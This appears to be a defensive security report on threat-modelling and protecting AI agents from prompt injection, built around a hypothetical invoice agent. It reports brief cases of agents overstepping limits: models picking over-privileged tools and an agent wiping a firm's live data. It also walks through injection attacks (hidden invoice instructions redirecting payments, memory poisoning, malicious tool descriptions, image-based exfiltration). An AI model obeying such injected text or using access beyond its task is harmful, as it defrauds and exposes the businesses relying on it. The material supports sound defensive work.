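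Tool descriptions are easier to overlook because they look like part of the product. An agent chooses between tools by reading a short description of each, written by its supplier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents more often select tools with persuasive descriptions, that tools can send instructions back to the model, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones. An update can also change the description of a previously harmless plug-in.

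An agent writes its own stored memory, but it may base what it writes on text from a stranger. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who repeatedly plants a false pricing rule in an AI travel agent's memory until the agent books chartered flights as free. *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, rates trust in memory as "uncertain" because text from past sessions and past users persists into later ones. Logs also often record what outsiders typed, such as a user name in a failed login or the name of a file that would not open, and an agent that reads logs to diagnose faults will read that text too.

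Most lists of entry points put messages from other agents last or omit them. The TROOPERS slides offer a usable rule for trusting another agent only as much as the least trustworthy input it reads. If the wholesaler's purchasing team had an agent that browsed suppliers' websites, the invoice agent should trust its messages no more than a stranger's web page.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

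Thirty paths are too many to discuss in a first meeting, but two short rules help identify dangerous designs early. One, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum later took up this rule.

Teams tend to underestimate the third ingredient, a way to send data out. Willison includes any web request, even one that loads an image, and any link a user might click. In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files even though the only messages it sent without approval went to the user's own inbox. Those messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening such a message sent data to whoever hosted the image.

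According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of the attacks of this kind that researchers reported, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes the same approach by limiting the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI also states that injected text can still affect the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells the user, a risk the trifecta does not cover. An invoice agent with no outgoing email, web access or links would pass Willison's test, but injected text could still cause it to pay a thief.

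Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record. An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh session should not act autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example, an assistant that reads and answers email, can satisfy the rule by reading only email from trusted senders, by working in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it, or by sending new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

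The invoice agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. Splitting the work into two sessions wouldn't make changing bank details safe. Even if the first session passed the second only a supplier's name and an account number, the account number could still be the thief's.

In *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any system that matters, so an agent without it can change only things of no consequence. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply repairs the rule but relies heavily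 on the word "sensitive", and a team that takes this to mean "confidential" will approve agents that it ought to stop.

An agent that cannot change anything can pass the Rule of Two and still cause a wrong payment. Suppose the wholesaler removes the agent's power to edit records and schedule payments, so that it only answers questions from the accounts team. It still reads strangers' invoices and the supplier file, but that gives it only two of the properties the rule counts, so it passes. A clerk asks which account to pay, the agent gives the number from a hidden instruction, and the clerk makes the transfer. OWASP describes almost exactly this attack on an office assistant. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's answers from the rule as a "lower consequence" result of injection, but a wrong account number in an answer can cost as much as a wrong one in a database.

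The phrase "in one session" leaves another gap, because a new session that loads memories from an old one may also load the stranger's text. Neither rule deals with an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake. Meta says so, and calls its rule a supplement to least privilege.

Both rules are still worth applying, the trifecta to find leaks and the Rule of Two to decide whether an agent may run unsupervised. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* (2026) recommended the Rule of Two to the law firm's clients in February. That doesn't make the rule a legal standard, but it makes it harder for a company with lawyers to say it had never heard of it.

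### What STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP add

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, and each one suggests a question about the invoice agent:

- Spoofing: could someone pose as a supplier?
- Tampering: could someone alter an account number?
- Repudiation: could a change go through with no record of who made it?
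- Information disclosure: could the supplier file get out?
- Denial of service: could a flood of invoices stop payments?
- Elevation of privilege: could a stranger's email use the agent's login?

STRIDE's questions are still useful, but according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), the method depends on each part of a system having a fixed role, while an agent behaves like a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. The security firm suggests treating an agent as a potential insider threat and using STRIDE together with MAESTRO. Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* as a method for examining systems of agents layer by layer. For a company with one agent and a handful of tools, STRIDE and a careful list of inputs are probably enough.

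MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. Once a team has mapped a path that an attack could take, it can check the catalogue for similar attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with large banks and technology companies helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. A new filter separates emerging techniques from mature ones, and the catalogue now changes monthly. Several entries describe attacks that misuse ordinary office work. In one that Zenity helped to write, the attacker hides stolen data in something the agent is allowed to produce, such as an email, a document or an update to a customer record. In another, which Zenity calls data poisoning, the attacker leaves harmful content where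 the agent's tools will later pick it up.

OWASP's guide is the most practical of the three for a deployer. It names 17 threats and begins with screening questions, such as whether the agent plans its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory, so a team can skip the threats that don't apply. It also works through sample systems, including an agent much like the wholesaler's that processes employees' expense claims. In one attack, a malformed but syntactically valid invoice leads that agent to email customer records to an attacker. In a slower attack, someone submits slightly altered false claims until the agent treats them as normal.

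These examples are invented and don't show how often such incidents happen, so OWASP's shorter list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), is a useful companion. It ties six of its ten entries to named incidents or demonstrated attacks, including the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. OWASP's scoring system for agent risks, which ranks tool misuse and access control violations among the most severe, may also help a team that can't agree on its ratings.

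A claimant's lawyer could ask why the wholesaler's threat model left out a swapped account number when OWASP's guide had used that example in December 2025.

### The invoice agent's threat model

Suppose the wholesaler's agent can also send email and open web links, uses a plug-in to read PDFs, keeps notes from one invoice to the next, and checks an error log so it can retry failed invoices. The main paths would then look like this.

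| Input | Who can write to it | Actions it can reach | Worst result | Control that cuts the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails and invoices, including scans | Anyone with the inbox's address | Change bank details, then schedule payments | Genuine payments go to a thief | The database holds each change until a person has called the supplier on a number already on file |
| The same emails and invoices | Anyone with the inbox's address | Read the supplier file and send email | A fraudster gets every supplier's details | The agent has no outgoing email |
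| Web pages that invoices link to | Whoever runs the site | Open web addresses that carry data out | The same leak, by another route | The agent has no web access |
| Notes in order records | Staff, who sometimes paste in suppliers' text | Accept a false invoice and schedule payment | The wholesaler pays for goods it never received | Ordinary software compares the invoice with the order and the delivery |
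| The agent's stored notes | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | Apply a false rule to later invoices | Wrong payments continue after the original email has gone | The agent keeps no free-text notes between invoices |
| The PDF plug-in's description and updates | Its supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems | Everything the agent's logins allow | Any of the results above | Staff approve one version and review each update; the logins allow little |
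| The error log | Anyone whose file name appears in it | Schedule a payment again | The wholesaler pays twice | The payment system rejects repeated invoice numbers |

The first path is the most serious. It takes one email, which anyone can send. The agent already changes bank details about 40 times a month, so one more change wouldn't stand out. The thief doesn't need to invent an invoice, because the supplier will keep sending real ones. Each invoice will match a real order and pass every check on price and quantity, but the payments will go to the wrong account until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

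A compromised plug-in could do more damage, but someone would first have to break into a software company or corrupt its product. The data leak is about as easy to carry out as the bank change, but the wholesaler can prevent it with little disruption by stopping the agent from sending messages, since an agent that matches invoices has little need to write to anyone. Changing bank details is part of the agent's job, so the wholesaler can't simply remove that ability, and somebody has to check the changes.

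Mapping the paths also reveals a weakness in that check. If the agent can edit suppliers' telephone numbers, an attacker can use it to change the number first and the account a week later, so the clerk's confirmation call will go to the attacker. The number has to be stored in a field the agent cannot edit. Some risk remains even then, because the clerk might skip the call or reach someone at the right number who answers carelessly. The finance director is probably the right person to accept that risk in writing, because they would have to explain the loss.

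### How the exercise goes wrong

Many teams examine only the chat box. Willison blames this on developers confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to say something embarrassing. Developers who think the two are the same decide that prompt injection is the model vendor's problem and ignore it. Only the wholesaler's own accounts staff type to its agent. A team that tested the agent by typing rude or devious requests would find little to worry about, but it would not have tested the route by which all 4,000 of the month's invoices arrived.

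Another mistake is to treat internal content as safe. The Salesforce attack worked because a stranger's words had moved into the company's database, where they looked like company data. Trust should depend on who wrote the text, wherever it is stored now. For example, Meta's sample design for an internal coding agent filters everything the agent reads by author. Few companies can do that for old records, which often don't show where a note came from. A sensible fallback is to treat any free-text field that could contain outsiders' words as untrusted.

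Threat models also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes the problem of documents that are stale as soon as they are written, and presents a tool that repeats the analysis automatically as the software changes. A wholesaler doesn't need that tool, but it does need a list of changes that require a review of the document: a new tool, credential, source of text, or connection to another agent. Suppose it removes the agent's email and web access, then six months later adds a web lookup to check suppliers' tax numbers. The lookup makes the data leak possible again, and the person who added it may never have seen the table.

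The change can also come from the vendor. Raghuram published the attack on Notion's agent the day after Notion released the version that made it possible. Even customers who had studied the older version carefully would have had an outdated understanding of the product. So product updates belong on the list of events too, at least when the release notes mention new tools or connections.

Finally, a company may have agents it has never listed. Mishcon de Reya warns of employees who install OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, on company systems without a security review, and cites a scan by the security firm Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies exposed to the internet. If someone in the wholesaler's accounts team has connected OpenClaw to the invoice inbox, the table above does not describe that agent.

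## How well defences against prompt injection work

The controls in the wholesaler's threat model do not rely on the agent recognising an attack. A vendor would probably offer something simpler, such as a model trained to ignore hostile instructions or a filter that catches them. Both lower the risk, and the best models of late 2026 resist far more attacks than those of a year earlier. But no vendor sells a model that resists every attack, and the designs with firm guarantees achieve them by restricting what the agent can do.

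### Training the model to resist

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers train models to put the deployer's instructions first and also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want, to make the models prioritise security.

This protection comes with the model and usually makes it only slightly less useful. Some loss is possible because legitimate documents also contain instructions. For example, an invoice may include a request to quote a reference number with the payment, which the wholesaler wants its agent to do.

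Training seems to work better against text that a user types (direct injection) than against text that arrives in documents (indirect injection). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection in the company's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The wholesaler's attackers would send invoices, so the relevant score is the one for indirect injection, which means roughly 29 failures in every 1,000 tests.

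Newer models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, covers attacks on agents that use a web browser. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 80.41 per cent of tests against Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, and in 0.68 per cent against Claude Mythos Preview.

### Filtering inputs and actions

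A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that checks text before the agent reads it or an action before the agent takes it. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that examine a model's input, output or internal activity. Other filters block a common route for leaks by stopping an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not publicly indexed. Anthropic's automated check on coding commands filters actions.

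Filters help much more in some settings than in others. In the April browser tests, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.6 from 80.41 to 7.43 per cent. The news site VentureBeat reports a much smaller gain for the same model when it operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The safeguards may have differed between the two tests, but a buyer can't assume a filter will work as well in one product as in another.

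Filters also take up staff time, because they stop some legitimate documents. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the wholesaler's invoices, someone would have to check about 40 a month. If eight hostile invoices arrived in the same month and the filter caught them all, five out of six alarms would still be false. The wholesaler could make the filter less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks.

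### What happens when attackers adapt

Many researchers test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first and change tactics when something fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could do this. The defences included specially trained models, filters, and prompts that mark outside text as data. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported success rates near zero.

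In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou makes a similar criticism of fixed benchmarks, based on public contests run by the security firm Gray Swan. Participants successfully attacked every agent, and 15 to 50 per cent of attacks also worked on other models. A criminal could therefore develop an attack on one company's product and use it against another company's customer.

Hostile invoices might fool the wholesaler's agent less often than nine times in ten, because the researchers were experts with time and many attempts, and they attacked older models than a company would buy in late 2026. Still, a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined thief. A deployer comparing products should ask whether the vendor's testers could adapt their attacks to the defence, and how many attempts they had.

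### CaMeL, step by step

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey hostile text. Developers can also assume that a model may obey whatever it reads, and build the system so that the text cannot choose the next action. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

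CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Suppose the wholesaler's accounts team tells a CaMeL agent to match the morning's invoices to orders and schedule the payments.

1. A planning model reads the team's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never sees an invoice.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the invoices.
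3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools. This model must return its answer in a fixed form, such as an order number, an amount and a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. The labels stay with the value, so an amount taken from an invoice still carries its label after the program adds tax.
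5. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the wholesaler has set. One rule might require the account number for every payment to come from the supplier file. If an action would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

Suppose one invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's account number. The second model's output may follow that instruction, but the model has no tools and the program has no step that changes bank details, so the attack fails even if nothing detects it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of guarantee deterministic, because ordinary code enforces the rule every time.

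The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not whether its facts are right. Hostile text could still make the second model report £10,000 for an invoice of £1,000, so the wholesaler would have to compare the amount with the order. Changes to bank details are harder to protect because the new account number has to come from the supplier's message. A thief's message would get the same label as a genuine one, so a rule can at most send the request to a person.

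CaMeL also makes an agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone has to write and maintain its rules. Usefulness falls further on open-ended work. An employee can't ask the agent to "do whatever this email asks", because the planning model would have to read the email to plan the steps.

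### Six designs for safer agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea more broadly in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How the wholesaler could use it | What it gives up |
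|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Staff type a request, and the model turns it into one of a few fixed actions, such as displaying an invoice. It never reads the result. | Any request that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before it opens an invoice. | It can't change the plan because of what it finds, and hostile text can still alter details within a step. |
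| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each invoice and returns a few fixed fields, which other software combines. | Anything the fields leave out. A poisoned invoice can still corrupt its own fields. |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the invoices. The model with tools handles only references to their contents. | The model with tools can't respond to what an invoice actually contains. |
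| Code, then execute | A model writes a program that ordinary software runs, as in CaMeL. | Tasks whose steps depend on the content of a document |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the email's text once it has extracted the order number. | The agent can't go back to the email to answer a later question. |

According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, and it recommends designing agents for particular tasks. This suits the wholesaler, whose agent repeats much the same steps 4,000 times a month. It would be less suitable for a company that wanted one assistant to handle whatever its staff thought of, because these designs remove much of that flexibility.

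### The latest attack success rates

A company that buys a finished product usually can't redesign it, so it will look at the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. These rates are easy to misread, and Claude Opus 5 alone has at least three.

According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate was 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing professional work, reports a rate of 10.0 per cent for the same model.

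PromptArmor starts with realistic tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones its researchers have discovered. The attacker's aims include stealing data and planting ransomware. The company sells security services and built the benchmark to defeat the newest models, so its rates may well be higher than an ordinary business would experience. The benchmark is still useful as an outside test that put Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 through the same tasks.

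| Model | Test and conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through the screen, one attempt, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software (The Decoder) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts (The Decoder) | 2.0% |
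| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection (Cross) | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Professional tasks, medium effort (PromptArmor) | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The same | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 10.0% (±4.2) |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra faced different attacks in different tasks, so this table does not show that Sol is safer. Some tests count each attempt separately, while others count a scenario as lost if any attempt succeeds. Testers may use old attacks or write new ones for the model they are testing, and may run it with or without the vendor's safeguards. They also define success differently. Dziemian (2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is harder than hijacking it openly. The 464 participants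 made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

Even within one benchmark, small gaps between models may be due to chance. For example, PromptArmor's margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap. Large gaps are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3 per cent and Grok 4.5 scored 91.4 per cent, so a company that chose its model only on price could end up with a far weaker one.

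If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a company will face, finding no successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. They aren't a random sample, and browsing is only loosely related to reading invoices. The wholesaler would get the best evidence from adaptive attacks on its own agent, with its own tools and instructions.

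### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each of n attempts independently succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose 100 of the 48,000 invoices the wholesaler receives in a year are hostile.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of at least one success in a year (100 attempts) | In five years (500 attempts) |
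|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

Cutting p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is a large improvement that a deployer should want. But the remaining one-in-ten chance of a successful attack each year is high if no other control protects the payment system. LLRX comments that stopping 99 per cent of attacks may be excellent for a spam filter but is unacceptable for a system that can disclose a client's files.

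Real results don't fit the formula's assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The Decoder reported that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. Under the formula's assumption, it would have been about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred.

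The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an agent might always fail in five scenarios out of a hundred and never fail in the other 95. Attacks would then succeed 5 per cent of the time on average, whether the attacker tried once or a thousand times in each scenario. That would be good for most companies but bad for any that used its agent in a situation like one of the five, and a company can't tell from the published average which group it is in.

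Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that make things worse. Attackers learn from their failures, and once a hostile invoice has worked, the same wording will probably work again until someone notices. The wholesaler might therefore see no thefts for two years and then six in a week. This makes the formula a poor forecast of losses, and it is best used to find out how low p would have to be.

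### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

If David C's comparison with SQL injection is right, training and filters can make prompt injection less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out, because a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. David C therefore advises companies not to use a language model where they could not tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. LLRX quotes Anthropic's advice against using its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, for actions that involve sensitive information. A deployer that ignored such a warning would struggle to argue that the vendor had promised complete protection.

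Falling attack success rates are one reason for optimism. On Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 attempts dropped from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, and Anthropic counts resistance to injection among the newer model's largest safety gains. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, June 2026) describes a public challenge, also encouraging, in which anyone could email an assistant running Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the file. Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection afterwards.

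However, the challenge was easier to defend than most business tasks. The assistant had instructions not to reveal the file, which was identified by name, and not to reply to emails. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. At first it also read emails in batches, so an obvious attack made it more likely to treat the messages that followed as attacks. An invoice agent is supposed to act on the emails it receives, so an instruction to change a supplier's bank details would look much less suspicious than a demand for a secret file.

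Designs such as CaMeL are a stronger reason for optimism because they don't depend on the model's judgement. They fix the agent's commands before the untrusted data arrives, roughly as parameterised queries do for a database. David C is probably right that it will remain possible to confuse the model, but an agent with a narrow job can be much safer than the model it uses.

The wholesaler knows in advance the steps for matching invoices and scheduling payments, so it could build or buy an agent that uses one of these designs. It should also choose a model that resists injection well and check which model the vendor uses, including after updates. Neither precaution would make changes to bank details safe, because an ordinary lie about a new account contains no hidden instruction for the model to resist.

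## Limiting what an agent can reach

A model that resists 98 per cent of hostile invoices will still act on the other 2 per cent, and the harm then depends mainly on what the agent's logins allow. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection might do little harm through an agent in a tightly closed environment, but could leak data or alter systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. A deployer usually can't retrain the model, but it can decide what the agent may log in to.

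### The confused deputy

David C's phrase "confusable deputy" refers to the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that the person lacks. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the standard example, which is much older than AI agents. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose a billing file in the protected directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it never checked the user's permission.

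An agent that reads email can fail in the same way. A stranger who can't log in to the wholesaler's supplier database can still email the agent, which has access to it.

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use an employee's login, but this gives it far more access than it needs. Suppose the accounts manager lets the invoice agent log in as her. It can now edit suppliers, approve payments, read the payroll and email anyone in her name. Matching invoices requires almost none of that access, but an attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice could exploit all of it. Because the agent and the manager share a login, the database would record a false change of bank details as her own work. A rule that only a manager may approve such changes would not help, because the agent is logged in as the manager.

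*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents. If a programmer connects an agent to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older, broad type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the programmer can open, and 16 of them can make changes. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read that one public repository would have prevented this.

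Giving the agent its own account doesn't solve the problem if that account has more access than the people who use the agent. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it answers. It acts as a confused deputy for an insider, who needs no hidden text to get the data.

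Authority can also grow as agents pass work to each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent that has a valid payment login, without mentioning that the original job was read-only. The payment system recognises the login but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

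### Whose authority the agent should use

A company can give an agent access in three main ways, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | How it works | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated user access | The agent acts for a named employee, using a token that identifies both of them | The agent can't do more than the employee may, and the logs show who asked | It needs an employee to act for, and a senior employee's access may be very broad |
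| Service account | The agent has its own login with fixed permissions | It can work overnight, and the company can switch it off without locking anyone out | Anyone who can influence the agent can try to use everything the account allows |
| Per-action authorisation | Software checks each request, including amounts and account numbers, before carrying it out | It can refuse one payment and allow the next | Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and every route to the action has to pass through the check |

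Delegating access through a token is safer than letting the agent use an employee's password, because the token can grant only a small part of the employee's authority and can show that an agent was acting.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper with contributors from companies such as Google, Amazon and IBM, applies all three arrangements to an invoice agent. The agent has its own identity and short-lived credentials, which let it read invoices and purchase orders and make payments within strict limits. When someone in accounts payable starts a session, the agent also receives a token that names that person. A sample rule allows a payment only if the person is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is 5,000 or less, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. If one agent delegates to another, permissions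 should shrink at each step and must never exceed those of whoever delegated the work.

The Coalition accepts a narrow service account for simple, low-risk jobs such as answering common questions, but puts financial operations in its strictest category. The wholesaler's invoices arrive at all hours, often when no employee is present to delegate anything. A sensible arrangement would be a service account that can do very little, with a separate check on every payment.

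### Setting up access, in order

1. Create an identity that only this agent uses, and record who is responsible for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a register of approved agents, with systems refusing any agent that isn't on it.
2. Issue credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that a company never changes, shares between agents or protects badly. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that delegated access should last for seconds or minutes.
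3. Separate reading from writing. The agencies suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that whatever reads a stranger's email has no login that can change a record.
4. List the tools and destinations the agent may use, and block everything else. The list should specify tool versions, web addresses and email recipients, because an approved email tool that can write to anyone is still a way out for data.
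5. Run the agent in an isolated environment, away from live systems. It should have only the files it needs, and no ability to alter the logs of its own actions.
6. Cap what it can spend and how fast it can act. The wholesaler's agent handles about 40 changes of bank details a month, so a system that stops it after ten in a day would rarely interrupt honest work.
7. Keep backups under a login that the agent doesn't have and can't obtain. A company that loses its live data to an agent, as the software firm PocketOS did, needs a copy that the same agent could not delete.
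8. Remove the access when the task ends. The Coalition's list includes cancelling tokens, erasing keys and withdrawing any rights the agent passed to other agents.

The later steps depend on the early ones. If the agent shared a login with three clerks, the wholesaler couldn't cap the agent's spending without capping theirs, or cut off its access without locking them out. The agencies also say companies should prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent that can change them can undo most of these steps.

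Access can be hard to remove while agents are running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned" agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them. It argues that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt work in progress, because a check at the start of a long task won't detect a change made halfway through.

To find out what access the agent needs, the wholesaler could run it on copies of last month's invoices and note which records it opens. The wholesaler could then grant access to only those records until someone gives a reason to add others.

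Much of this work falls to the deployer. Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, says deployers should fit an agent's permissions to the setting where it works, require fresh authorisation for anything outside that scope, and keep agents from having excessive access to the machines they run on. It also says agent developers should build checks on tool use and cloud platforms should supply isolated environments. The guidance describes least privilege as a baseline requirement for agent security, but says the principle is not yet an enforceable regulation. More detailed American guidance is still being developed, and NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper.

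### Why the limits belong outside the model

A prompt injection can override the agent's instructions, so the payment system itself has to block payments to unapproved accounts. Many companies may assume that their agent software already does this.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, checked the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a company choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the company has authorised the values the model supplies, such as an amount or an account number. Unless the company adds this check, an agent with permission to update a payout account can change it to any account.

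Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock shop, using a prepared output in place of a hijacked model's. The output was a request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal process carried it out. The same request then went through ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's program for checking each request against a fixed policy. ScopeGate refused it because the account was not on the shop's verified list. In a related test, two real models received a subtle fraudulent message and tried to make the unauthorised payout ten times out of ten, but ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

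These were mock payments, and the tester had built the defence, so the perfect score is better evidence for the method than for ScopeGate's reliability. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a careless comparison failed to catch. Ordinary code can have flaws too, but once a programmer has fixed one, persuasive text in an invoice can't undo the fix.

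The verified list is only as reliable as its source. Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing in the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the wholesaler's software automatically added each new account number the agent found to the verified list, the payment check would approve the thief's account.

A company also cannot rely on the model to use only the access it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switch to one after a temporary fault. In one test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. Training can make this less frequent, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) observes that controls outside the model keep their guarantees whatever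 the model does.

However, *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission check that ignores the content and quantity of data can't stop a leak through a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see. The wholesaler's payment reference is such a destination. If the agent can write any text there, a dishonest supplier could receive another supplier's details along with its payment, so ordinary software should fill in the reference from the wholesaler's own order number.

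### How much access agents have in practice

Nobody seems to have measured the permissions of a representative sample of companies' agents, but several 2026 studies measured parts of the problem.

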